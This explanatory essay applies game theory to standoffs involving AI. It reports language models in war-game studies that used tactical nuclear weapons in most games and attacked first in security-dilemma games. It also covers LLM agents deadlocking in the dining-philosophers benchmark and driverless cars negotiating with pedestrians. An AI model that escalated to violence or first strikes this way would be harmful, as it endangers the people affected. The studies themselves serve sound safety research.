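The same scoring helps explain why at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The strongest conventional action is numbered 100 and the first nuclear strike 450, so a side could gain a lot of territory by going from conventional to nuclear weapons.

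Models that behaved this way in a real standoff would be like Abreu and Gul's stubborn types. Two such models would never settle, so their standoff would end only when one was beaten or somebody intervened.

Some of the same models do give way when the rules make it worthwhile. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, built 1,535 high-stakes scenarios with the structure of classic games. They had 15 models play against copies of themselves, with each side making one decision. In the 379 scenarios based on the game of chicken, both sides cooperated in 77% of cases on average. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each reached the best joint outcome in 91%. Conceding is easier in these scenarios because both sides can yield at once and neither has to lose a war.

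This restraint was fragile. When Cobben and colleagues told six models that the players had a binding contract, crashes in the chicken scenarios rose from 6% to 38%. When the players exchanged messages, crashes rose to 26%. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on, so the two sides could crash when each expected the other to yield.

### Striking first in a repeated security dilemma

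*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studies first strikes in a much simpler game. The game models a security dilemma, in which steps that make one side safer endanger the other. Two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes for each agent from best to worst: attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and staying peaceful while the other attacks.

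The game stopped after ten periods, but the prompt described the number as unknown. Chupilkin compared this baseline with three variants: one with a third agent, one in which the agents were told that there were exactly ten periods, and one in which they could send public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war, meaning that at least one agent attacked.

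| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before the agents had any experience of each other. This is consistent with both fear and greed, because in a single round attacking protects an agent from being attacked first and is also the best reply to a peaceful opponent. GPT-5 argued for the protective motive, saying that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst outcome. Precautionary or preemptive arguments made up 28% of the agents' private reasoning entries in the baseline and 34% with three agents, though Chupilkin cautions that these entries are generated text and may not reveal why an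 agent acted. The game cannot test preventive war, in which a side attacks because it expects to become weaker, since no agent's strength changes.

Adding a third agent raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Because another agent is another potential attacker, the war rate would have risen by about 6 points even if every model had attacked as often as it did in the two-player baseline. The rest of the increase came from agents that became more aggressive. About 49% of agents attacked in the baseline and 62% in the three-player games. The change was clearest for Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline.

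The prompt did not specify whether agents would receive a payoff once or in every period, which affects the best choice. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. If agents receive one payoff, when the game ends, attacking immediately is always better. Against a peaceful opponent it earns 3, the most that waiting could earn, without the risk of being attacked first. Against an attacker it earns 1 instead of 0. If agents receive a payoff every period and expect five periods of peace, peace is worth 10, and attacking is better only if the chance that the other side is about to attack exceeds seven in eight. Sonnet wrote about an ongoing stream of peaceful outcomes, while GPT-5 focused on the worst that could happen in the current period, so the gap between them may partly reflect different readings of the rules.

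When agents knew which period was last, war broke out in all 80 games, and in 60 of them it began in the first period. Gemini explained this by reasoning backwards from period 10. Attacking is best in that period, so there is no peace left to protect in period 9, and the same is true of every earlier period. This argument holds if agents receive a single payoff, but it can fail if they receive one every period, because an attack also ends the payoffs. With values of 10, 8, 4 and 0, waiting in period 9 and fighting in period 10 yields 12 (8 + 4), while attacking a peaceful opponent in period 9 yields 10. Two agents that trusted each other to wait could therefore keep the peace until the final period, but only one of the 80 games lasted that long.

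Both studies link a known end to aggression, but for different reasons. In Payne's game, a losing side has a reason to strike late, while in Chupilkin's, nobody is behind and the end date encourages both sides to strike at the beginning. A known end does not always have this effect, however. GPT-5.2 knew about the 40-turn limit when it played a copy of itself in Payne's game, but neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons during the full 40 turns.

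Allowing agents to send messages reduced the war rate by 22.5 percentage points, but agents could not read a message until the period after it was sent. First-period wars fell from 51 to 33, so almost all of the reduction happened before any agent had read a message. The prospect of communication, or the way the prompt described it, must have caused this early reduction. Messages may have helped prevent later wars, but only one baseline war began after the first period.

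Chupilkin defends the results by pointing out that no variant raised the war rate in one model and lowered it in another. The order of the four versions also stays the same if any one model is left out. He argues that no study could test every possible wording, and that trivial changes may create a different game. These checks make it unlikely that a single model produced the overall pattern. They do not address how often peace is rewarded, which is a matter of incentives and not just wording.

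### Framing and later tests

Payne's Cold War setting may have encouraged the models to act out a nuclear crisis. He answers this objection by noting that each model played both states and that the three behaved very differently under the same framing. This is good evidence that the setting did not dictate one style of play, but he ran no comparable games without it, so we can't tell how much it raised escalation across all three models. Presentation can affect how models play. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios, the rate at which models reached the best joint outcome fell by 10.6 points on average.

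League and Dawson (2026) expected escalation after reading Payne's results, but did not find it in the first game they report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a long-standing border dispute, and over several turns carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson argue that the source of AI escalation is still unknown. Their game had its own scenario, so it does not directly replicate Payne's, but it suggests that nuclear use is not inevitable when language models play nuclear powers.

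Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that his study had not been peer-reviewed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so a repeat of the study would need to test those and vary the deadline within each scenario.

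*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about specific crises. In one, China is striking American nuclear forces, and the options range from taking no action that might escalate the conflict to launching a nuclear first strike. In one sample answer, a model rejected both extremes and threatened to use nuclear weapons. A single choice like this can show how a model would open a standoff, but not how long the model would hold out.

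## Software agents that wait for one another

The models in Payne's crisis games were rivals, but agents can also block one another when they share a goal and gain nothing by holding out. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. The forks stand for anything that only one program can use at a time, such as a file or a database record.

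### Five agents and five forks

On each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats and then releases them automatically. Each agent sees only its own two forks. When two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. Every agent's prompt included instructions to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. A run lasted at most 30 steps.

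Suppose all five agents see that both of their forks are free, and each takes the left one, which they can all do because no two agents have the same left fork. Each now needs its right fork, which the agent beside it is holding. The first agent waits for the second, the second for the third, and so on to the fifth, which waits for the first. If they all keep the forks they have, none of them will ever eat.

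*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) lists two of the conditions behind such a deadlock: agents keep what they hold while they wait for more, and their waits form a circle. An agent that puts its fork down breaks the first condition. But five identical agents might all put their forks down on one step and pick them up again on the next. This is livelock, in which agents stay active without making progress. In the first version of DPBench, a run ended as soon as every agent was hungry and held exactly one fork, so the agents had no chance to back out. Its deadlock rates therefore measure how often agents got into the circle, not whether they could have escaped from it.

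| Agents | Deadlock, all acting at once | Deadlock, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2 is 11% to 47%, so the model may be no worse than random play. Gemini is clearly worse, and its agents also ate about half as many meals per step as the random agents.

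Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the deadlocks to agents that reason alike and therefore act alike. In one run with three copies of GPT-5.2, each agent wrote that a consistent order would help and took its right fork, which blocked all three. Their rule was consistent, but it gave every agent the same move. The textbook solution orders the forks themselves. With five agents, the forks are numbered from 1 to 5, and each agent takes the lower-numbered of its two forks first. Four agents then start on the same side, but the agent between forks 5 and 1 starts on the other. It competes with a neighbour for fork 1, and the loser holds nothing, so the agents cannot all end up holding one fork while waiting for another.

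When agents act in turn, the last one can see that a neighbour has already taken one of its forks. If it leaves the other fork alone, the neighbour on that side can eat. Claude's 60% deadlock rate in this condition has a different cause. Its agents waited on about 36% of their moves, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and in the failed runs they alternated between waiting and reaching for forks they couldn't get. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted these runs as deadlocks because nobody made progress before time ran out, although no circle had formed. The agents had no private reason to wait, since their instructions concerned only the group's meals. Their waiting looks more like a habit of deferring to others, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari suspect that a prompt discouraging it would help.

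### What ended Gemini's deadlocks

In a revised version of the study, Hasan and BusiReddyGari changed one thing at a time for Gemini, with all agents acting at once.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Ordering rule | 0% | 0.73 |
| Randomised timing | 0% | 0.28 |
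| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| Goals removed from the prompt | 100% | 0.00 |

The successful changes all made it easier for identical agents to do different things, which computer scientists call symmetry breaking. The ordering rule did this directly by requiring even-numbered agents to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take their left fork first. Any agent whose first fork was gone had to wait empty-handed. In two pairs of neighbours, both agents then reach for the same fork, and the one that fails to get it holds nothing.

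This rule produced the most meals but shared them badly. Every run yielded exactly 22 meals, with a fairness score of 0.41 on a scale where 1 means equal shares. Working through the rules by hand gives the same total and score, with three agents getting 10, 6 and 6 meals and the other two getting none. Whenever a contested fork comes free, the lower-numbered neighbour wins it again, so the other waits for the whole run. A different tie rule, such as favouring the agent that has gone longest without eating, could fix this without bringing back the deadlocks.

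Under randomised timing, agents were asked to wait a step or two now and then instead of always grabbing a fork at once. Unlike in a war of attrition, the only purpose of the randomness is to keep the agents from moving in step. Waiting left the agents idle some of the time, and they ate less than half as much as they did under the ordering rule.

One round of messages did not help. In the first version of the study, GPT-5.2's deadlock rate was 25% without messages and 65% with them. Neighbours received each message only after its sender had moved, and GPT-5.2's actions matched its stated plans 29% of the time. With three rounds of messages before anyone moved, agents could learn a neighbour's plan and change their own. This required four to five times as many calls to the model, whereas the ordering rule required one extra paragraph in the prompt.

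With no deadlocks in twenty runs, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested these changes on only one model, which Google has since replaced. But the drop from 90% is far too large to be chance. The agents deadlocked without a rule and ate steadily with one, so their waiting was not strategic.

### Locks that last for minutes

Software usually manages shared resources with locks. In one standard scheme, a program takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it changes, and keeps its locks until it has finished. If two agents have both read a configuration file and then both try to change it, they will deadlock, because neither can get an exclusive lock until the other releases its shared one.

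Databases can tolerate this because their transactions are short and the system can cancel and restart them. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges developers of multi-agent systems to take such conflicts seriously, points out that database transactions finish in microseconds, while language models take seconds to minutes. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ten tasks in which they needed the same resources. Under standard locking, there were 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and running the agents in parallel was only 4% faster than running them one after another.

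The usual way to break a deadlock, cancelling one of the agents, is also harder here. Cancelling an agent can throw away minutes of reasoning, and if it has already changed a live server, the locking system cannot undo the change. Numbering the resources, as with the forks, would prevent circular waiting, but each agent would have to know at the start everything it would need. As Lyu and colleagues note, an agent often works out its plan only as it goes.

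Letting the agents work without coordination was fast, but only 13% of trials ended correctly. In CoAgent, agents work without locks. The system fixes at launch the order in which their work should appear to have happened. This order determines who goes first, as early arrival did for Kummer's baboons. The system notifies an agent when another's change may affect something it has read, and the agent then judges whether its plan still holds and repairs the parts that don't. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one by one, and its correctness was within 5% of that method's.

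### A chore that any agent could do

In all these cases, no agent gained by making another wait. That changes when one agent has to do a costly job that benefits them all. Suppose several coding agents, each working for a different company, share a test server that has crashed. Any of them can repair it for 10 dollars of computing time, and each minute of downtime costs every company 1 dollar. Every company needs the server back, but each does better if another company's agent repairs it.

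This is a war of attrition with many players, in which conceding means doing the chore. Let n be the number of agents, K the cost of the chore and c the cost of waiting per minute. Let k be each agent's concession rate. As with the two vans, an agent randomises only if waiting a moment longer costs as much as it can expect to save. The other n − 1 agents together do the chore at a rate of (n − 1)·k, which saves the waiting agent K, so c must equal (n − 1)·k·K. That gives

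k = c / ((n − 1)·K).

With two agents, this rate is the same as in the alley example, with the cost of the chore in place of the prize. If K = 10 and c = 1, each of two agents steps in at a rate of 10% a minute, so their combined rate is 20% and the average wait is 5 minutes. With five agents, each steps in at a rate of 2.5% a minute, so the combined rate falls to 12.5% and the average wait rises to 8 minutes. In general, the average wait is (n − 1)·K / (n·c), which approaches K/c, or 10 minutes in this example, as the group grows.

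Adding agents doesn't lower the expected cost for any of them. Each of the five pays 8 dollars for waiting and has a one-in-five chance of paying 10 for the repair, for an expected total of 10 dollars. An agent alone with the server would repair it at once for the same 10 dollars, whereas the five together spend 50.

The same effect appears in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which agents have only one chance to act. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises the standard prediction that as the group grows, each member becomes less likely to volunteer, and the chance that anyone volunteers also falls. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, uses a three-player version in which every player gets 4 points if at least one volunteers, and each volunteer loses 1.5. In the mixed equilibrium of that game, there is a 23% chance that nobody volunteers. With five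 players, it would be 29%.

In DPBench, by contrast, larger groups deadlocked less often. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari increased the group from five agents to ten, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 77% to 17%. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of runs with three agents and 25% with five. Deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, so one agent acting differently is enough to prevent it. If each agent independently reached for the left fork first with probability 80%, all five would do so 33% of the time and all ten only 11%.

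One agent is enough to resolve either case, but the cases differ in how each agent reacts to the size of the group. An agent at the table has no reason to behave differently when there are more forks and philosophers, whereas an agent near a broken server has a reason to wait longer when it has more neighbours, because somebody else is more likely to make the repair. If all five agents kept the 10% rate of the two-agent case, the average wait would fall to 2 minutes. Instead, each slows down so much that the average wait is longer than with two agents.

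The five agents could avoid waiting by using a roster. If they all know whose turn it is, that agent does best to repair the server at once, since nobody else will. Over many crashes, each company then pays an average of 2 dollars per crash. A roster is another way to break symmetry, but here it also removes the temptation to hold back and let another agent do the repair. An agent that can pretend not to have noticed the crash may still try to skip its turn.

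### Work left until the last step

Many chores can be put off without penalty until a deadline. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025), in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, call this a labour game, in which a group must complete U units of work within T steps. On each step, every agent either works, at a cost specific to that agent, or idles at no cost. If the work is unfinished at the end, each agent incurs a failure penalty. An agent's capacity is the failure penalty divided by its cost per unit, which is the most units it would do to avoid failure. For example, an agent with a failure penalty of 1 and a cost of 1/12 per unit has a capacity of 12.

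An agent that could do the whole job alone and knows nothing about the others will start as late as it can, because delay carries no penalty and leaves more time for someone else to help. With ten units of work and 14 steps, it idles for four steps and then works until the end. Schiavone and colleagues prove that in their model, every successful job finishes on the very last step, however long the time limit. They conclude that without a hard deadline, the agents would put the work off forever. This is because idling carries no penalty in the model, whereas in the server example waiting costs a dollar a minute, so somebody eventually acts.

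Once an agent has done a unit, the others can infer that it is willing to finish the job. Two agents that each have a capacity of 12 both do one unit when ten steps are left. Eight of the ten units then remain, which they can do together in four steps, so they idle for five steps and work through the last four. Agents whose capacity is smaller than the whole job never contribute. If no agent is willing to do the whole job alone, the work never starts, even when all of them would benefit from sharing it.

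That last result depends on how the agents reason about one another. Suppose two agents are each willing to do six of the ten units. If each expects the other to work on the last five steps, neither gains by skipping one, because it would save a sixth of a point of effort but incur a failure penalty of 1. This is also an equilibrium, and the agents finish the job. Schiavone and colleagues rule it out by having agents assume that others will help as little as possible. Two capable agents may also divide the work unevenly, with one doing all ten units while the other idles, since losing ten twelfths of a point is still better than failing. The theory gives a good reason for working late, but who does the work depends on what the agents expect of each other.

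Schiavone and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train four agents on the game, each with its own network. The job was 10 to 12 units, and the agents' capacities were 12, 12, 6 and 2. After about 10,000 games, the two most capable agents each did roughly half the work, the weaker two each did less than one unit per game on average, and the group usually finished on the last step. The time limit was only two to four steps longer than a lone agent needed, which left little room for a late start. But the agents did delay, since two of them working steadily could have finished in about half the time.

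Schiavone and colleagues cut the cost of each agent's first unit by 90% to make starting less risky for weaker agents. Those agents then did about one unit each, but the group still tended to finish at the last moment, and the weakest agent was worse off than before. Letting the agents see each other's costs also got the weaker ones to take part, but more jobs failed.

The discount spreads the work more evenly but doesn't reduce procrastination. A more direct fix would be to penalize every agent for each step the job remains undone. As with the vans, larger penalties for waiting might leave the agents no better off overall, but that need not matter to a designer who wants the job done early, since the penalties are only numbers in a training program.

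### Language models in a war of attrition

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, had language models play the two-player war of attrition. Both players were copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. On each step, each player chose to continue or surrender, and the survivor won a prize worth 5. The first step of waiting deducted 2 from a player's payoff, and each later step deducted half as much as the one before. If both were still in at step 30, this counted as a mutual surrender, and both took their accumulated deductions. The players could exchange messages.

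Even before extra training, games tended to end early, but a notable share ended with both sides surrendering, especially near the final step. After training, mutual surrenders disappeared, and one side surrendered while the other won. When the costs drifted at random, as in Gieczewski's model, the results were similar but the games lasted longer.

The early endings are weak evidence that the models weighed the cost of waiting, because in this game most of that cost comes at the start. Waiting for ever would cost only 4, which is less than the prize. A player that has lasted three steps has already lost 3.5 and risks at most another 0.5 by staying to the end. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's chance of surrendering falls from 29% at the first decision to 17% at the second and 9% at the third, and about 24% of games reach the forced end. So players who randomised correctly would also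 produce many early endings and a sizeable group of games that ran to step 30. Some of the long games were errors, because the program treated an answer it couldn't parse as a decision to continue.

We can infer even less from the trained models about what a model would do by itself. Their training rewarded moves that fit a known equilibrium, and both players used the same trained network, so they could learn a shared habit about who gives way. Conversation alone does not always produce such a habit. In the game of chicken, the players sent sensible messages but still struggled to settle who should swerve. They settled this reliably only after Huh and Mohapatra added another model, trained to write extra rules for the players.

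Huh and Mohapatra call their work preliminary, and it covers one small model with one prize and one starting cost. A sharper test would keep the cost of each step constant within a game and vary it between games. If the models played the mixed equilibrium, doubling that cost would roughly halve the average wait.

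## Driverless cars, pedestrians and other drivers

People who share the road with a driverless car can learn how it behaves. Engineers commonly program these cars to stop for any pedestrian in their path, and a pedestrian who knows this has no reason to wait. Each pedestrian who steps out delays the car by a few seconds, and on a busy street the next may step out before the car has moved. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, in which a robot that is too cautious makes little or no progress among people.

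*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats meetings between cars and pedestrians as a game of chicken. Millard-Ball argues that on most streets today, pedestrians let cars go first even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car is neither, so people can cross safely wherever it has room to brake, and other vehicles can cut in front of it for the same reason. This is a thought experiment, but *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites a questionnaire and an analysis of street video whose results are consistent with it.

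A driverless car that always brakes is in effect committed to yielding, which favours pedestrians and other drivers because it gives them a reason to go. The van that locked itself into waiting for an hour made a commitment that favoured itself, since its opponent then had a reason to reverse.

### What a small threat achieves

Suppose a car and a pedestrian are about to reach the same spot at the same moment, and each decides once whether to yield or go ahead. Yielding always means a 2-second delay, and each would accept a 100-second delay to avoid a collision. Going ahead is therefore as bad, on average, as a delay of 100·p seconds, where p is the probability that the other side also goes ahead. This equals the delay from yielding when p is 2%, so in the symmetric equilibrium each side goes ahead 2% of the time. They collide in 0.04% of encounters, or one in 2,500.

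A 2% risk is just enough to make the pedestrian willing to wait, but it doesn't help the car. Counting collisions, each side expects to lose 2 seconds. If the car always yielded, it would still lose 2 seconds, but the pedestrian would lose nothing. In 96% of encounters, both sides yield and hold each other up. If they took turns instead, each would lose one second on average, with no collisions.

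The car has a stronger reason to go ahead if yielding to one pedestrian lets a whole crowd cross. But in the mixed equilibrium, as with the vans, the longer delay makes the pedestrian more likely to go ahead, not the car. If yielding delays the car by 30 seconds, the pedestrian goes ahead 30% of the time and the car still only 2%.

### Sequential Chicken

Real encounters last several seconds, and each side can watch the other and change its speed. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models such an encounter as a series of chicken games, now known as Sequential Chicken. The model divides both paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They can't stop or swerve, and they can signal only through their speed.

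If only one side slows down, the tie is broken. The other side passes first, and both go fast from then on. If both make the same choice, they stay level and face the same decision again, closer to the crossing point. If they reach that point together, they collide, which harms both.

The solution works backwards from the last decision. In a simplified version, a slow turn loses 2 seconds, a collision counts as losing 100, and slowing once is enough to let the other pass. At the last decision, the two collide if they make the same choice, even if both slow down. If p is the probability that the other side goes fast, going fast loses 100·p seconds on average, and slowing loses 2 + 100·(1 − p). These are equal when p is 51%, so each side slows with probability 49% and expects to lose 51 seconds. That expected loss becomes one of the outcomes in the game one step earlier, and so on back to the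 start.

Ten squares before the last decision, each side slows only about 23% of the time, because it still has many chances to yield. If the encounter starts there, about 1% of ties end in a collision, far more than in the single round. This is partly because players tend to put off yielding, and partly because players in the model, unlike real cars, can't stop completely, so two who both slow down at the last moment still collide.

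Fox and colleagues concluded that when position is the only signal of intent, optimal play by both sides must include some chance of a collision. They took this as a reason to look for other kinds of signal and control.

The results are less clear when a collision would hurt one side more. Camara and Fox report that the weaker side then yields more often, as one would expect of a pedestrian facing a car. But in the mixed equilibrium of the single round, the pedestrian would yield less often than the car, just as the van with more to lose from a crash held its course more often. Chicken has several equilibria, and Fox and colleagues use their own rule to choose among them, so their prediction that the weaker side yields more often may depend on that rule as much as on the danger.

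### A slow vehicle and 27 pedestrians

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model with a real one-person driverless vehicle. They asked 27 people to cross in front of it 20 times each. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres a second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. The participants had to place a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to a similar degree.

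A safety operator sat in the vehicle holding down a switch that cut the power when released. The printed instructions said that the vehicle might try to pass first. They also said that the operator would abort the crossing if the participant was in danger, in which case the participant would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

The vehicle estimated when it and the pedestrian would each reach the point where their paths crossed. If one would clear the point before the other arrived, the vehicle drove on normally. Otherwise, it chose randomly between full and half speed every half second, using probabilities from the model.

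Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 involved a conflict of this kind. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of them and the vehicle in 43%. These percentages are weak evidence of which side bargained harder, because the operator started the vehicle closer the next time if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost.

The timing of the pedestrians' decisions is more informative. When the vehicle had not yielded, the chance that the pedestrian already had rose from almost zero at 4 metres to almost one at the crossing point. The model reproduced this curve well, but in the best fit a collision was only as bad as a 3-second delay. Taken literally, this value implies that participants would have accepted being hit to save four seconds.

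Soni and Fox suggest that the participants were partly protecting their personal space. In the model, a "collision" means that both sides occupy the same box, so it can also represent a near miss. The anthropologist Edward Hall described a personal zone that extends about 1.2 metres from the body, and people feel uncomfortable when a stranger enters it. If people would accept a few seconds of delay to avoid that discomfort, a car could get them to yield by coming close, without putting them in danger.

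But the low figure could also mean that the participants felt safe. A vehicle moving at 0.2 metres a second would hardly hurt anyone, and the operator was there to stop it. The operator made three emergency stops, and in each case the participant admitted to testing the operator. All three said they would have been less aggressive without this protection.

Earlier experiments don't settle the question. Camara and Fox report that pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory also behaved as if a collision were as bad as a delay of about 3 seconds. They suggested that the participants treated the task as a competition because they felt safe and knew they were being watched. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit the participants, the fitted penalty for a collision was close to infinite. People therefore seem to put a low penalty on a collision when contact would be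 harmless, as one would expect if they simply felt safe. Invasion of personal space may still have played a part, since two people walking towards each other also come uncomfortably close. Soni and Fox propose giving closeness and contact separate penalties in future models.

The fit is also weak within the last metre, where the model predicts that pedestrians yield about half the time, but almost all of them yielded. This matters for safety because all of the model's collisions come from those final decisions, though Soni and Fox consider it unimportant because few pedestrians get that far without yielding. The fit also assumes that both sides use the same collision cost, although the vehicle's controller used a cost of 100 seconds.

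### The dispute over threatening pedestrians

Camara and Fox acknowledge that, under their model, if a car can penalize pedestrians only by hitting them, its makers must program it to cause an occasional crash. The two researchers call this undesirable and unethical, and propose smaller penalties that the car would use more often. They prefer having the car move into a pedestrian's personal space, and mention horns and jets of water as other options under discussion.

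Camara and Fox note that if a car is programmed to collide deliberately, a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated, and therefore as murder. The law on milder penalties is unclear. Camara and Fox know of almost no precedent for engineers deliberately designing a civilian system to harm members of the public, even if many others benefit.

In a consultation that began in November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether a driverless car should ever edge through a group of pedestrians blocking its path. Their consultation paper, quoted in Forbes' *Law Commission asks if driverless cars can nudge pedestrians*, described such groups as one of the most difficult challenges for automated vehicles. According to IAM RoadSmart's *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), most respondents thought that edging through at the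 expense of safety would never be acceptable, but a few thought cars would struggle to make progress without a small but credible threat. IAM RoadSmart, a road safety charity, was concerned that a car might fail to detect someone in a crowd, which is a risk even if the car is meant only to come close to people.

A threat speeds up traffic but makes pedestrians wait. If ten people each wait 2 seconds so that a car with one passenger can save 2 seconds, the street loses 18 seconds overall. With a full bus and one pedestrian, making the pedestrian wait saves time overall. A mild threat may also stop working, because people who learn that a car always stops 30 centimetres away may get used to the discomfort and keep walking.

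A traffic light or a priority rule avoids the contest by setting who goes first. But a pedestrian who is certain that the car will brake can still cross on red, so pedestrians need another reason to obey. A fine could provide one without any threat from the car. If a pedestrian values time at 18 dollars an hour, or half a cent a second, stepping out to save 2 seconds is worth one cent, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 50-dollar fine costs five cents on average. The chance of a fine would have to exceed about one in 170 to deter the same pedestrian from skipping a one-minute wait.

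A drawback of enforcing jaywalking laws is that it can require the authorities to identify people as they walk around. Camara and Fox mention reports that Shenzhen, China, tried using face recognition to send fines to jaywalkers. Millard-Ball notes that cities could also keep traffic moving by removing crossings and fencing off the pavement. Or they could give busy streets to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge of the district, so the slow progress of driverless cars would no longer be a problem.

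### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has moved away from very deferential driving. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her the change was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco because the streets get busy. He said cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive.

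WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with Bindley, gives an example from four-way stops. A Waymo used to always let the other car go when both arrived at the same time. Now, if the Waymo arrives first, it is more likely to take its turn. It can do this without threatening to hit anyone, because both drivers already know from the order of arrival who should go. A car that never takes its turn makes that rule less useful to everyone.

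Bindley also describes behaviour that has less to do with taking turns. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. A man on a crosswalk saw one start to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. Bindley's interpretation is that the cars are like a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but the reasons Ludwick gave concerned traffic flow rather than pedestrians or drivers exploiting the cars. He also said Waymo designs the cars to respect the rules of the road, though those rules can conflict. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck must either cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic.

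Waymo says its cars have had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. The figure doesn't compare the cars before and after the change, so it can't show whether the new driving style is more dangerous.

A more assertive car still has to judge whether the other side will yield. Kumar (2026), in *Self-Driving Negotiator*, tested six language models on this judgement, using written descriptions of traffic instead of camera images. In one scenario, the car meets another at a junction, and the other driver may be determined to go or willing to yield. A driver that always goes ahead succeeds in half the cases and crashes in the other half, while one that always stops never gets through. In the second, a pedestrian may be crossing or may only step towards the road and stop. In the third, the car has to merge into a lane where another driver may or may not make room.

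The best model succeeded in 68% of cases on average, compared with 58% for a policy of always going ahead. Several models did well at the junction but waited too long for pedestrians. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in 98% of junction cases but only 17% of pedestrian ones, where it usually ran out of time without hitting anyone. When the other car at the junction first braked as if to yield and then drove on, Qwen3-30B's success rate fell from 90% to 40%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 100%.

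The simulator decides at random whether the other road user will give way, so a model that holds back is waiting for information and cannot make them yield by waiting longer. None of the six models is among today's leading ones, and the results are not direct evidence about the software in Waymo's cars. But they show that a driver can freeze even when no pedestrian has learned to exploit it.

### Stopped cars that were not bargaining

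On 6 December 2025, three empty Waymo cars blocked a street in San Francisco, and a resident who couldn't get out called it a "Waymo standoff". A video of it drew more than 3 million views. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reported the company's explanation that two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street. A third car coming downhill couldn't get past. A man in a yellow vest eventually came to deal with the cars.

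The cars were probably following a rule to stop after contact and wait for staff. Waymo did not confirm this, but it fits the order of events better than bargaining does. All three cars belonged to one company, so none had anything to gain from outlasting the others. The cars also don't seem to have been waiting for each other in a circle, as the deadlocked language-model agents were. The third car needed the other two to move, and those two seem to have been waiting for a person.

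Two weeks later, a much larger stoppage had a similar cause. On 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune reported that some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of the junction. One resident counted five at the junction outside his flat. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

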